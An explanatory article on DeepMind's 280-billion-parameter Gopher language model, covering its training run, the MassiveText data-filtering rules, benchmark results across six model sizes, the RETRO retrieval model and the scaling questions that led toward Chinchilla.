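# DeepMind's Gopher language model and the research published with it

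## What DeepMind trained and what it published

Gopher is a language model with 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, trained it at the end of 2020, announced it on 8 December 2021 and never released it to the public. The model itself is now of historical interest, but dataset builders were still using and arguing about DeepMind's rules for selecting its training text in 2026.

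The announcement covered three papers. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, described Gopher and five smaller models and tested them on 152 tasks. A second paper sorted 21 risks of language models into six areas. The third introduced RETRO, a model that looks up passages in a large text database as it predicts text. In the company's blog post that day, *Language modelling at scale*, Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) presented RETRO as building on the other two papers because it reduced the energy needed for training and made a model's output easier to trace to its sources.

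Outside observers saw Gopher's publication as DeepMind's public entry into a field that OpenAI led. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, had shown that one large model could handle many language tasks. DeepMind was known for a Go-playing program and for predicting the structure of proteins. It had done far less work on language than its rivals or even its sister company Google, as Kahn (2021) wrote in *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension*. In *Import AI 277*, Clark called Gopher DeepMind's response to GPT-3 and said the company had joined Microsoft, Inspur and Huawei among the developers of large language models.

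### How such a model works

A language model computes how probable a piece of text is. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gopher's vocabulary holds 32,000 of them, and on web pages a token averages a little over four characters. The model then goes through the text in order and, from everything that came before, gives a probability to each candidate for the next token. The probability of the whole text is the product of these steps:

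P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". After "The ship sailed into the", a well-trained model gives a high probability to "harbour" and almost none to "teaspoon". In training, the software checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. Because the correct answer is simply the next token in the text, nobody has to label anything by hand, and the model can be trained on books, news and web pages in bulk.

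Gopher is a Transformer, the same type of neural network as GPT-3. It represents each token as a list of 16,384 numbers, which 80 layers rewrite in turn. Each layer first applies attention, which computes for each position how much weight to put on every earlier position and mixes in their contents in those proportions. The list for a pronoun can thus include information from a name forty words earlier. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's list separately. Attention takes roughly 4 × 16,384² parameters per layer and the feed-forward network 8 × 16,384², which comes to about 258 billion over 80 layers. Nearly all the rest of the 280 billion parameters encode how far apart two tokens are. Rae and colleagues took the basic design from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and made two changes, one of which was this encoding of relative distance. It allowed them to test the model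 on longer stretches of text than the 2,048 tokens it processed at a time in training.

A model that only continues text can still answer questions if they are written as text to continue. In few-shot prompting, the user writes some solved examples into the input, such as three English words with their French translations, and then adds a fourth English word alone. The most likely continuation is the missing translation. The model's parameters do not change. DeepMind ran most of its tests of Gopher this way, usually with five examples.

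### The training run

The Gopher family has six models, with 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. DeepMind trained each on 300 billion tokens, as many as OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Neighbouring sizes differ by a factor of roughly three to five, except for the two largest, which differ by a factor of 39. The family's evidence about very large models therefore comes from a single model, which DeepMind could not train more than once because of the cost.

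Gopher trained on 4,096 of Google's TPUv3 chips for 920 hours, a little over 38 days, in November and December 2020. Its parameters, together with the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each of them, took up 2.5 tebibytes, enough to fill 160 TPUv3 cores, which have 16 gibibytes of memory each. The engineers therefore split both the parameters and the averages across chips. To save more memory, they discarded intermediate results and recomputed them when needed, which added about a third more arithmetic. Including this recomputation, the run took 6.31 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications used to measure training compute. The 7.1-billion-parameter model took about a fiftieth of that. Rae and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because the figures exclude development work and interruptions.

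Their carbon estimate needs only a few more numbers, and anyone can redo it:

- 4,096 chips × 920 hours = 3.77 million chip-hours
- × 283 watts per chip = 1,066 megawatt-hours
- × 1.08 for the data centre's overhead, such as cooling = 1,152 megawatt-hours
- × 0.33 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent per megawatt-hour = 380 tonnes

For comparison, the Gopher paper cites an estimate of 552 tonnes for GPT-3. The least certain inputs are the 283 watts, which is itself an estimate, and the 0.33 tonnes, which is a figure for the month before the run started. The calculation covers only the final run of the largest model, leaving out the five smaller models, testing and chip manufacturing.

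### What went into MassiveText

DeepMind collected its own training text during 2020 and named it MassiveText. The dataset holds 10.5 terabytes of text, or about 2.35 trillion tokens, and 99% of it is English, excluding code. DeepMind trained Gopher on about an eighth of this and did not sample the sources in proportion to their size.

| Source | Tokens held (billions) | Share of training | Tokens drawn (billions) |
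|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb (DeepMind's own web collection) | 506 | 48% | 144 |
| Books | 560 | 27% | 81 |
| C4 (an existing web collection) | 182 | 10% | 30 |
| News | 676 | 10% | 30 |
| GitHub code | 422 | 3% | 9 |
| Wikipedia | 4 | 2% | 6 |

Wikipedia is the only source the model trained on more than once. Rae and colleagues fixed the shares of Wikipedia and code in advance, tried seven ways of dividing the remaining 95%, and kept a mix that led to good predictions on all four of their test sets. More books improved predictions on passages from novels, and more C4 did the same for C4.

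Most of the work went into MassiveWeb, because most web pages are useless for training a model. They are machine-made filler, strings of keywords for search engines or scraps of social media. The team first removed pages that were not in English and pages that failed SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit content. It preferred SafeSearch to a list of forbidden words because earlier research had found that such lists also remove harmless writing associated with minority groups. The team then extracted the text from the remaining pages. The readable part of a good page tends to sit in neighbouring blocks at the same level of its HTML, so the software looked for those blocks and turned them into plain text, keeping indentation, line breaks and bullet points.

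Then the quality rules, which later builders came to call the Gopher rules. A page stayed in only if it met all of them:

- between 50 and 100,000 words, with a mean word length of 3 to 10 characters
- no more than one hash sign, and no more than one ellipsis, per ten words
- no more than 90% of lines starting with a bullet point, and no more than 30% ending in an ellipsis
- at least 80% of words containing a letter of the alphabet
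- at least two of the words *the*, *be*, *to*, *of*, *and*, *that*, *have* and *with*

The last rule looks trivial. It catches pages that pass as English but contain no English sentences, such as lists of product codes.

DeepMind also removed repetitive pages, partly because language models of the time often produced repetitive text and repetitive training data was a suspected cause. A page failed if more than 30% of its lines or paragraphs were duplicates. It also failed if its most frequent two-word sequence made up more than 20% of its characters, with limits of 18% for three words and 16% for four. A shop page would therefore fail if "add to basket" made up a fifth of its text. For longer sequences, the software counted all the duplicates together, and the limit fell from 15% at five words to 10% at ten.

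To deduplicate the data, the software removed exact copies of documents and then looked for near-copies. It listed every run of 13 consecutive words in each document, then divided the number of runs that two documents shared by the number of distinct runs in both together. If the result was above 0.8, it deleted one of the two at random. Two documents with 1,000 runs each reach 0.8 when they share about 889. The last stage used the same measure to remove training documents that resembled four of the test sets. Several tests that DeepMind later used for Gopher, including MMLU and BIG-bench, did not exist yet, so this stage could not filter for them.

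### Why rules and not a classifier

DeepMind chose not to select text with a classifier, a quicker method that other laboratories used. Those laboratories trained a small model to tell a "gold" set such as Wikipedia from ordinary web pages, and kept whatever it scored highly. Rae and colleagues argued that such a filter could unintentionally favour one demographic group and erase dialects from the data. They also considered using an existing language model to rank pages by probability, but repetitive text is easy to predict and so would rank high. They removed sexually explicit pages but deliberately kept other toxic text. They wrote that removing it can introduce new biases against marginalised groups, and that a model must have seen some abuse to recognise it. According to the datasheet for MassiveText, the collection went through no ethical review.

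To test the processing stages, the team trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on versions of MassiveWeb with progressively more processing, each cut down to 5 gigabytes of text. The quality rules dramatically improved prediction on three test sets, and deduplication improved it substantially further. The fully processed version gave better results than both C4 and OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from the forum Reddit. Deduplication probably helps more at full size, because a larger collection contains more copies. The experiment supports the quality rules but does not show whether they work better than a classifier, the alternative DeepMind had rejected, because no model in the comparison was trained on MassiveWeb text selected that way. The experiment also did not measure performance on dialects. According to the model card, Gopher predicts some dialects, such as African American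 English, less well.

### The Gopher rules after Gopher

DeepMind did not release MassiveText or the software behind it, but it published the thresholds, and other groups rebuilt the filters from them. *Mangosteen* (2025), which describes a Thai corpus and which of the rules need changing for Thai, reports that the open English corpus Dolma uses all of the rules. *From Data to Device* (2026) applies filters modeled on Gopher's to German, for a model small enough to run on a phone. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites that consist mostly of machine-generated text, keeps Gopher's limits of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16 for two-, three- and four-word sequences. The largest open projects also use checks derived from Gopher's. For *Olmo 3* (2025), rules on length, characters and repetition did much of the filtering in a series of steps that removed 76% of the starting pool.

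It is harder to tell how much good text the filters remove along with the bad. In *FLUX* (2026), a standard set of document filters that includes Gopher's raised a small model's average test score but removed 44.8% of the tokens. In *CuraWeb*, a data project at the Chinese company Meituan, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied the conventional rules with their original thresholds to 39.1 billion web documents and kept 32.6% of them. They kept 87.3% after dropping five rules, loosening three and exempting pages on mathematics, science and code from the rules entirely. Their clearest example of a rule that removes good text is the one on alphabetic characters, which filters out pages full of formulas as well as garbled pages.

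A higher survival rate does not prove that the extra pages were worth having. Li and colleagues next used a trained model to score the remaining pages for qualities such as coherence and completeness, and removed about a third of them. DeepMind would not let a model judge quality. Li and colleagues still share much of DeepMind's worry, since they criticize two leading web corpora, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, for relying on a single quality classifier that narrows the range of text.

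In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ask whether filters help at all. They made five filtered versions of a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, the public archive of the web. One version used only Gopher's repetition filter, which left 45.3% of the text, and another used only its rule on common English words, which left 50.4%. Small models did better on filtered text, but from 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the unfiltered sample overtook all the others if they went over it enough times. The result holds where compute is plentiful and text is scarce, whereas DeepMind in 2020 had eight times more text than it could use. Mohri and colleagues estimate that leaving a pool of 240 trillion tokens unfiltered might start to give better results at around 10³⁰ FLOP, some 1.6 million times the compute of Gopher. Their finding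 is a reason to doubt the rules for future models, but it does not count against DeepMind's own ablation.

### Updates that did not register

In an appendix on lessons learned, Rae and colleagues reported that storing Gopher's parameters in bfloat16 was a mistake that had hurt the model. They had used this number format to save memory and time. It takes 16 bits instead of the 32 in the usual float32, and covers the same range of magnitudes with far fewer digits. Near 1.0, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.008 apart, while Gopher's learning rate, which sets the scale of each adjustment, never rose above 0.00004. Ordinary rounding would remove a change that small every time. The team had foreseen this and used random rounding, which gives a small change a small chance of moving the parameter to the next value, about one in 200 in this example. But later analysis showed that many parameters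 still had not changed over many steps.

The team then compared four set-ups on the 417-million-parameter model. Random rounding did better than plain rounding but fell short of full precision. Keeping a float32 copy of the parameters for the updates alone, and converting it to bfloat16 for the rest of the computation, matched full precision and ran 1.4 times as fast. Nobody retrained Gopher, so how much the error harmed it is unknown. Only the two largest of the six models had their parameters in bfloat16, so comparisons across the family, if anything, understate the benefit of extra size. A smaller error affected mathematics, because the software that prepared the text removed the superscript formatting from exponents. Speaking in 2025 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling "Thinking"*, Rae remembered the early training of models above 100 billion parameters as being at "an alchemy stage",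 with many parts that could go wrong.

### A year unpublished, and no release

Rae and colleagues dated Gopher to December 2020 on its model card, a standard form that describes a model and its intended uses. They listed DeepMind's own researchers as the intended users and wrote, "We will not make this model available publicly," without giving a reason. They also did not explain in the announcement why a year had passed since that date. The closest thing to a stated policy is a passage in the main paper, quoted by Clark at the time, that lists controlled or staged release among several ways to limit the harms of language models in general. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's vice president of research, told Kahn that selling access was "not the focus right now."

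More people have tried to explain why DeepMind did not build something like GPT-3 first. In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, a former employee attributes this to culture rather than ability or resources, arguing that a laboratory that measured itself by papers in elite academic venues was unlikely to invest heavily in a project with no clear target or route to publication. *Book review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, says that the company underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while. (Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data or training compute.) Both accounts fit what Oriol Vinyals, one of Gopher's developers, told Kahn on the day of the release, that DeepMind saw language and scale as one part of a broader portfolio. But DeepMind finished training Gopher, which is larger than GPT-3, in the same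 year that GPT-3 appeared. It was months behind in building such a model, and neither account explains why the public did not learn of Gopher for another twelve months.

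## Benchmark tests across six model sizes

When DeepMind published, it reported results on 152 tasks. They include the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test based on academic and professional exams, and 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection written by many research groups. Another 20 measure only text prediction. DeepMind compared Gopher with other laboratories' models, which differed from it in both size and training text. It also compared the six models in the Gopher family, which were all trained on the same text. Claims about what a larger model does better have to rest on the comparison within the family.

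On most tasks Gopher did not write an answer. The software computed the probability that the model gave to each option as the next piece of text, and counted the most probable option as its choice. For text prediction, DeepMind used bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) ÷ number of bytes in the text

P(text) is the probability the model assigns to the whole text, and one byte holds about one English letter. A model that predicts the text better assigns it a higher probability, which gives a lower figure.

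### Gopher against other laboratories' models

Other groups had published language model results for 124 of the tasks, and Gopher beat the best of those results on 100. The main models for comparison were GPT-3; Jurassic-1, a model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs similar in size to GPT-3; and Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters.

Much of the difference between Gopher's results and those of other models follows the training text. Books made up 27% of Gopher's training mix and 16% of GPT-3's. On a test set of old books, Gopher needed 0.656 bits per byte, where lower is better, and Jurassic-1 needed 0.890. Gopher did worse than Jurassic-1 on chat logs from a technical support channel, at 1.09 against 0.857. GPT-3, though smaller than Gopher, was better at recalling facts with no text to consult. It answered 71% of the quiz questions in TriviaQA,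 and Gopher answered 57%. GPT-3 led by less than two points on a similar test, Natural Questions, and Rae and colleagues suspected that this was because it made heavier use of Wikipedia. Size alone does not explain Gopher's wins. Megatron-Turing has nearly twice as many parameters, but it scored 47.9% on RACE-h, a set of reading questions from high-school English exams, where Gopher scored 71.6%.

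### Gopher against the smaller models in its family

For each task, Rae and colleagues compared Gopher with the best of the five smaller models. Gopher's score was more than 25% higher on 79 tasks, higher by a smaller margin on 57, and no higher on the other 16. These are relative gains, so a rise from 40% to 50% counts as 25%. The largest gains were in medicine, science and technology, the social sciences and the humanities.

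| Accuracy (%) | 417M | 1.4B | 7.1B | Gopher (280B) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | 25.7 | 27.3 | 29.5 | 60.0 | 25 |
| RACE-h, reading | 27.2 | 26.0 | 30.6 | 71.6 | 25 |
| TriviaQA, recalling facts | 8.6 | 18.8 | 36.1 | 57.2 | near 0 |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 51.9 | 62.1 | 68.5 | 74.5 | near 0 |
| Abstract Algebra (MMLU) | 23.0 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 25.0 | 25 |
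| High School Mathematics (MMLU) | 27.0 | 24.8 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 25 |
| Temporal Sequences (BIG-bench) | 20.9 | 21.9 | 25.4 | 19.0 | 25 |

DeepMind's best-known number is Gopher's score of 60.0% on MMLU, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3, 34.5% for ordinary people recruited online and an estimated 89.8% for experts in each subject. Gopher narrowed the gap between GPT-3 and the experts from 45.9 points to 29.8, or by about 35%, which Rae and colleagues generously described as almost halving it. They also compared the score with forecasts from a competition in September 2021, which on average put the best system at 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Gopher, which had finished training nine months before those forecasts, beat the June 2022 figure.

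The gains on MMLU were generally largest on questions that mainly require knowledge. Scores on World Religions rose from 30.4% at 7.1 billion parameters to 84.2% with Gopher, while scores on High School Physics rose only from 27.8% to 33.8%. Global Facts was an exception. It is one of MMLU's purest tests of knowledge, but Gopher scored only 38.0% on it, five points above the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

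The models' fact-checking was tested on FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia that are each supported, refuted or impossible to settle from the available evidence. Given only the claim, Gopher told supported claims from refuted ones 78% of the time, and larger models did this better. But accuracy at telling refuted claims from unsettled ones stopped rising at about 1 billion parameters. Rae and colleagues concluded that larger models check facts better because they know more facts, not because they understand misinformation more deeply. When the prompt also contained the evidence, Gopher slightly beat the best system trained for the task, but its advantage over the 7.1-billion-parameter model was small. That version of the test may also be easier than it looks, because the researchers used random Wikipedia sentences as the evidence for unsettled claims, and a model can probably recognize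 that these are irrelevant.

Larger Gopher models were more accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, whereas in several earlier model families the larger models gave more false answers. Accuracy rose with size in every version of the test that DeepMind tried, but most of the headline improvement required a longer prompt that listed the answer options and included ten solved examples. With that prompt, Gopher reached 43.7% and the smaller models stayed near 22%. With the original prompt and no options listed, the scores were 22.5% at 1.4 billion parameters, 25.3% at 7.1 billion and 27.3% for Gopher, where guessing gives 22.6%. The test also puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage in comparisons, because its designers selected questions that GPT-3 got wrong.

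### Where size made little difference

Rae and colleagues wrote that scale appeared to hurt performance on Abstract Algebra and High School Mathematics, but the scores are weak evidence of this. The Abstract Algebra scores are all whole percentages, which fits a test of 100 questions, so Gopher answered three fewer correctly than the 7.1-billion-parameter model. Its 23.7% on High School Mathematics fits 64 correct answers out of 270, and guessing would give about 67. All the models with published scores performed close to chance, and the larger ones had learned nothing useful for these questions that the smaller ones lacked.

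Gopher's score of 19.0% on Temporal Sequences is harder to attribute to chance. In this task, the model reads a person's schedule for the day and picks the period when that person could have gone somewhere. Each question has four options, so random guessing would average 25%. The scores are consistent with about a thousand questions, too many for chance to explain the gap. Something in the questions led Gopher to choose wrong options, but DeepMind did not identify it.

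DeepMind tested common sense with four established benchmarks, which ask, for instance, how an everyday scene continues or which household method would work. Accuracy rose with model size on all four, but the relative gains were modest because the smaller models already did fairly well. GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing scored within 1.5 points of one another on two of the tests, HellaSwag and PIQA, although they range from 175 to 530 billion parameters. Gopher scored 79.2% and 81.8% on these, while the best systems trained for the tasks scored above 90%. Its results on the common-sense tasks in BIG-bench were mixed. It doubled the best smaller model's score on Riddle Sense, from 34.1% to 68.2%, but scored about three points below the best smaller model on Causal Judgment.

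### A worked example: Figure of Speech Detection

Gopher's largest relative gain was on a BIG-bench task in which the model names the figure of speech in a sentence. The detailed results give 12.73% for the 7.1-billion-parameter model and 52.73% for Gopher:

(52.73 − 12.73) ÷ 12.73 = 3.14, a gain of 314%

Rae and colleagues report this 314% gain in their main text, but there they give the smaller model's score as 16.8%, which would make the gain 214%. Somebody probably got 16.8 by dividing the larger model's 52.7 by 3.14, mistaking a gain of 314% for a ratio of 3.14.

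The scores of all six models on this task are multiples of 1/55, but 16.8% is not. The scores suggest a test of 55 questions, of which Gopher got 29 right and the smaller model 7. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 59 questions for the public version. Scores on three other tasks also fit fewer questions than the public versions contain: 44 of 47 for Identify Odd Metaphor, 66 of 70 for General Knowledge, and 22 of 31 for GRE Reading Comprehension. All four totals are the largest multiples of 11 that fit within the public number of questions, as if the software had tested questions in groups of 11 and dropped an incomplete last group.

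Gopher was clearly better at figures of speech, even though the test had only 55 questions. The 314% figure is much less reliable, because the gain would have been 190% if the smaller model had got three more questions right. Relative gains also depend on the smaller model's score. On General Knowledge, the score rose 41 points, from 53.0% for the smaller model to 93.9% for Gopher. That is almost the same number of points as on Figure of Speech Detection, but the relative gain was 77%. If a smaller model already scores above 80%, the relative gain can't exceed 25%.

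Small tests can also make a larger model look worse. On GRE Reading Comprehension, Gopher scored 27.3% and the 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 50.0%, which seems to contradict the results on RACE. These scores represent 6 and 11 correct answers. On Mathematical Induction, Gopher's apparent decline is a difference of one question out of 66.

### How far the design supports the claims

Rae and colleagues wrote that scale seems to "unlock" an ability on some tasks. MMLU and RACE appear to fit that description, since the smaller models score close to chance and the 280-billion-parameter model scores much higher. On TriviaQA and LAMBADA, accuracy rises with each increase in model size. Because there was no model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, the results cannot show whether an ability grew steadily across that range or appeared suddenly.

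Part of the leap comes from how DeepMind presented the questions. On RACE, the prompt listed the lettered options and the model had to predict the right letter. DeepMind also tried OpenAI's method for GPT-3, which leaves out the list and scores the full text of each answer. This raised the smaller models' accuracy and lowered Gopher's. DeepMind reported the results from the lettered format, which favoured Gopher, so the jump from 30.6% to 71.6% partly measures the ability to use a lettered list, and the lead over GPT-3 is not a like-for-like result. MMLU used the same format. The 7.1-billion-parameter model scored close to chance on MMLU but answered 36.1% of the TriviaQA questions correctly without options, which suggests that it had learned more facts than its MMLU score implies.

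Rae and colleagues argued that the breadth of the tests made up for training Gopher only once. Testing many tasks makes the averages more reliable, but it cannot show whether a second run would have reversed the result on any particular task. Exam questions posted online may also have been in the training text, because the filtering of MassiveText could not cover MMLU or BIG-bench. All six models would have been trained on the same leaked questions, but a larger model can memorise more, so leaks would exaggerate the benefit of size. The risk is lower for BIG-bench, because people wrote its questions by hand and took steps to keep them from being collected off the web.

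Later research found that this dependence on set-up is common. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) proposed a formula linking a model's prediction error to its average score over many tasks, but left the prediction of individual tasks to future work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined the 46 tasks from that study individually. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. They also compared two studies that shared some tests. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study and showed a clean upward trend in the other, and the studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. So an average over 152 tasks is much better evidence about Gopher than the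 curve for any one of them.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with many different hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that engineers choose before training. Small models were far more sensitive to these settings than larger ones, and the team could recover a reliable scaling law with 256 combinations per size but not with 4 or 16. If DeepMind tuned its 44- and 117-million-parameter models too lightly, their scores would exaggerate the benefit of size. The number-format error in the two largest models would have the opposite effect.

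### Mathematics after Gopher

Rae and colleagues offered two explanations for Gopher's weak performance in mathematics. The training objective may be at fault, because a model improves its average prediction most easily by learning large numbers of associated facts, whereas mathematics is hard to compress into something that helps predict the next token. Alternatively, Gopher may still have been too small. Once a model has learned most of the easy material, poor reasoning would account for more of its remaining errors, and training at a larger scale might then produce new reasoning abilities. They did not choose between the two explanations, but for some kinds of mathematics and logic they thought it "unlikely that *scale* alone will lead to performance breakthroughs."

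Neither explanation accounts for how little room the tests gave Gopher to work through a problem. It had to assign a probability to an answer straight after the question, so any calculation had to happen in one pass through its 80 layers. In early 2022, researchers at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples in the prompt include their intermediate steps. The model then writes out its own steps, and each step becomes input for the next. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Big-Bench Hard*, researchers collected the BIG-bench tasks on which no tested model had beaten the average human rater, and found that sufficiently large models improved substantially when the examples showed the reasoning. Temporal Sequences is one of those tasks.

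Google's Minerva, also from 2022, combined written reasoning steps with further training on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. From 2024, developers added reinforcement learning on reasoning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks its answers, and training makes the successful reasoning more probable. This changes the training objective from predicting what people wrote to reaching a correct result.

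AFP reported in July 2026 that models from two Chinese companies had each scored full marks on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems (*AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*, The Standard). InternetUA identified the companies as Huawei and Xiaohongshu and reported that only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well (*Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі*, 2026). Xiaohongshu said that its model had worked without human help and that the organisers had graded its solutions.

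Developers changed the prompts, the training text and the objective as well as the size, so these results do not refute the claim about scale alone. If anything, the success of reinforcement learning fits the suspicion that next-token prediction was a poor way to teach models mathematics. But size mattered too, since written reasoning steps helped large models far more than small ones. Gopher may also have had mathematical ability that a test without written working could not reveal. Rae and colleagues also made the broader suggestion that the weak results might mark a limit of the large-scale language-model approach, and that turned out to be wrong.

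## Experiments on better uses of compute: RETRO and Chinchilla

Rae and colleagues looked for ways to get a better model from the same training compute, but most of what they tried helped little. In one experiment, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to imitate the output probabilities of the 7.1-billion-parameter one. Its perplexity on C4 was 28.6, compared with 29.5 for a model of the same size trained normally and 21.7 for the larger model. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) They could delete only 20 to 30% of a model's parameters before its predictions got noticeably worse. Two bigger changes, letting the model look up text and training a smaller model on more text, helped much more.

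### How RETRO looks text up

An ordinary language model has to store facts in its parameters, and a larger model needs more arithmetic for every token. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, moved part of that memory into a searchable database. Their model, RETRO, works in four steps:

1. Software cuts a text collection into chunks of 64 tokens. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar text. The database stores the embedding with the chunk and the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. BERT is "frozen", meaning that its parameters never change, so the embeddings need computing only once.
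2. The software also cuts the text that RETRO is reading into 64-token chunks, embeds each one and finds the database chunks with the closest embeddings, its neighbours. RETRO trained with two neighbours per chunk from a database of 600 billion tokens. In tests it used more neighbours and 1.75 trillion tokens.
3. A small two-layer Transformer, the encoder, processes each neighbour and its continuation.
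4. In every third layer of the main model, after the first few, chunked cross-attention works like ordinary attention, but on the tokens of the neighbours.

A chunk can use only the neighbours found for the chunk before it. If one chunk ends "The Great Fire of London began in a bakery on" and the next begins "Pudding Lane", a search with the second chunk would return passages about Pudding Lane and reveal the words the model is supposed to predict. It would also be impossible when the model is generating text, because the second chunk does not exist yet. A search with the first chunk finds other accounts of the fire, and their continuations may well name the street. The continuations alone gave 56% of the benefit of retrieval, compared with 22% for the matching chunks alone.

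### What RETRO achieved

Borgeaud and colleagues trained RETRO models of 172 million to 7.5 billion parameters, each with an ordinary Transformer for comparison. RETRO predicted text better than the ordinary Transformer at every size. On the Pile, a public collection of texts from many sources, the largest RETRO beat both Jurassic-1 and Gopher on most of the test sets. It gained nothing on mathematics problems or technical chat logs, perhaps because the search found nothing useful there.

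On Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles, adding retrieval from Wikipedia to a small model lowered perplexity from 22.96 to 18.97. Retrieval from the full database lowered it to 3.92, partly because the database contained pieces of the test articles that deduplication had missed. On the Natural Questions question-answering benchmark, RETRO scored 45.5% after further training on the task. The ordinary model, which had no passages to consult, scored 30.4%, and the best specialised system scored 54.7%. RETRO's passages came from a separate search system, so the test measured only how well it used the evidence it was given.

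The team also converted existing models to RETRO by freezing their parameters and training only the new encoder and cross-attention, on 3% as many sequences as the original training. The converted models performed almost as well as RETRO models trained from scratch.

DeepMind published three figures for RETRO's savings, which measure different things. The paper's abstract gives 25 times fewer parameters than GPT-3 and Jurassic-1. The actual ratios are 23 and 24, and they reach 25 only if RETRO's size is rounded down to 7 billion. The blog post's "order of magnitude" fits the comparison with DeepMind's own ordinary Transformers, where retrieval helped about as much as ten times the parameters on some test sets. This is the fairer comparison, since the training text was the same. Rae and colleagues' figure, a cut of more than ten times, is for training compute. A common approximation for that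 is 6 × parameters × tokens:

- GPT-3: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP
- RETRO: 6 × 7.5 billion × 419 billion = 1.9 × 10²² FLOP

The ratio is about 17, but the calculation for RETRO leaves out embedding and searching the database, so "more than ten" is reasonable. All three figures concern text prediction, and Borgeaud and colleagues did not test RETRO on MMLU or BIG-bench.

### Copying, generalising and tracing

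RETRO could score well by copying test passages that were also in its database. To check, Borgeaud and colleagues measured the longest run of tokens that each test chunk shared with its ten nearest training chunks. RETRO benefited from overlap more than ordinary models did, but it still predicted better than they did on chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens. The researchers took this as a sign that RETRO could generalise.

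*On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) disputes that conclusion. It measured the improvement token by token and found that the vast majority came from tokens that overlapped with the retrieved neighbours. Where there was no overlap, retrieval made predictions slightly worse on balance. Even a short run of shared tokens can include a name that is hard to predict. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) reports that RETRO's gains correlated more closely with the number of shared tokens than with the similarity of the embeddings.

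If RETRO mostly copies, its output should be easier to trace, as DeepMind promised in its blog post. Given the opening of *Hamlet*, RETRO continued the scene correctly, and the passages it retrieved contained those lines. But the evidence for traceability was a handful of such samples, and nobody measured how often the retrieved passages accounted for what the model wrote. With retrieval switched off, RETRO still predicted text about as well as an ordinary model, so much of its output can come from its parameters rather than the retrieved passages. Information from passages retrieved for earlier text also travels forward through ordinary attention. A retrieved passage is therefore only a possible source. DeepMind's later model, GopherCite, quoted its evidence instead.

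Researchers at NVIDIA trained their own RETRO models for *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) and found them better overall than standard GPT models, especially on tasks that need knowledge. *Retrieval-Pretrained Transformer* (2023) trained the search itself to prefer passages that helped predict the text to come. *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency* (2025) later compared RETRO models trained with different limits on overlap between the input and the retrieved passages. Commercial products mostly put search results into the prompt of an ordinary model instead, which is simpler because it requires no change to how the model is built.

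### Gopher falls short of the trend

RETRO could draw on about ten times as much text as a model of the time normally saw in training. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) took RETRO's success as a hint that the amount of data mattered more than people had thought.

In an appendix to the Gopher paper, Rae and colleagues plotted prediction error against model size on logarithmic axes. A power law, in which each doubling of size cuts the error by the same proportion, appears as a straight line on such a plot. The models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters lay close to a straight line, but Gopher did noticeably worse than that line predicted. The power law held for old books but failed badly for Curation Corpus, a set of article summaries. Extending a line through the 417-million and 7.1-billion models gives Gopher a perplexity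 of about 5.5 on that set, but its actual perplexity was 7.75.

Rae and colleagues offered two possible explanations, that Gopher was under-trained or that the power law stops holding at that size. They could not use the Gopher family to tell which was right, because all six models had trained on the same amount of text. The bfloat16 error may also have contributed.

### How to divide a compute budget

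Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a laboratory with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. According to OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, ten times the compute was best used on a model with 5.5 times the parameters, trained on only 1.8 times the tokens. Most large models that followed, including Gopher, were trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of their size.

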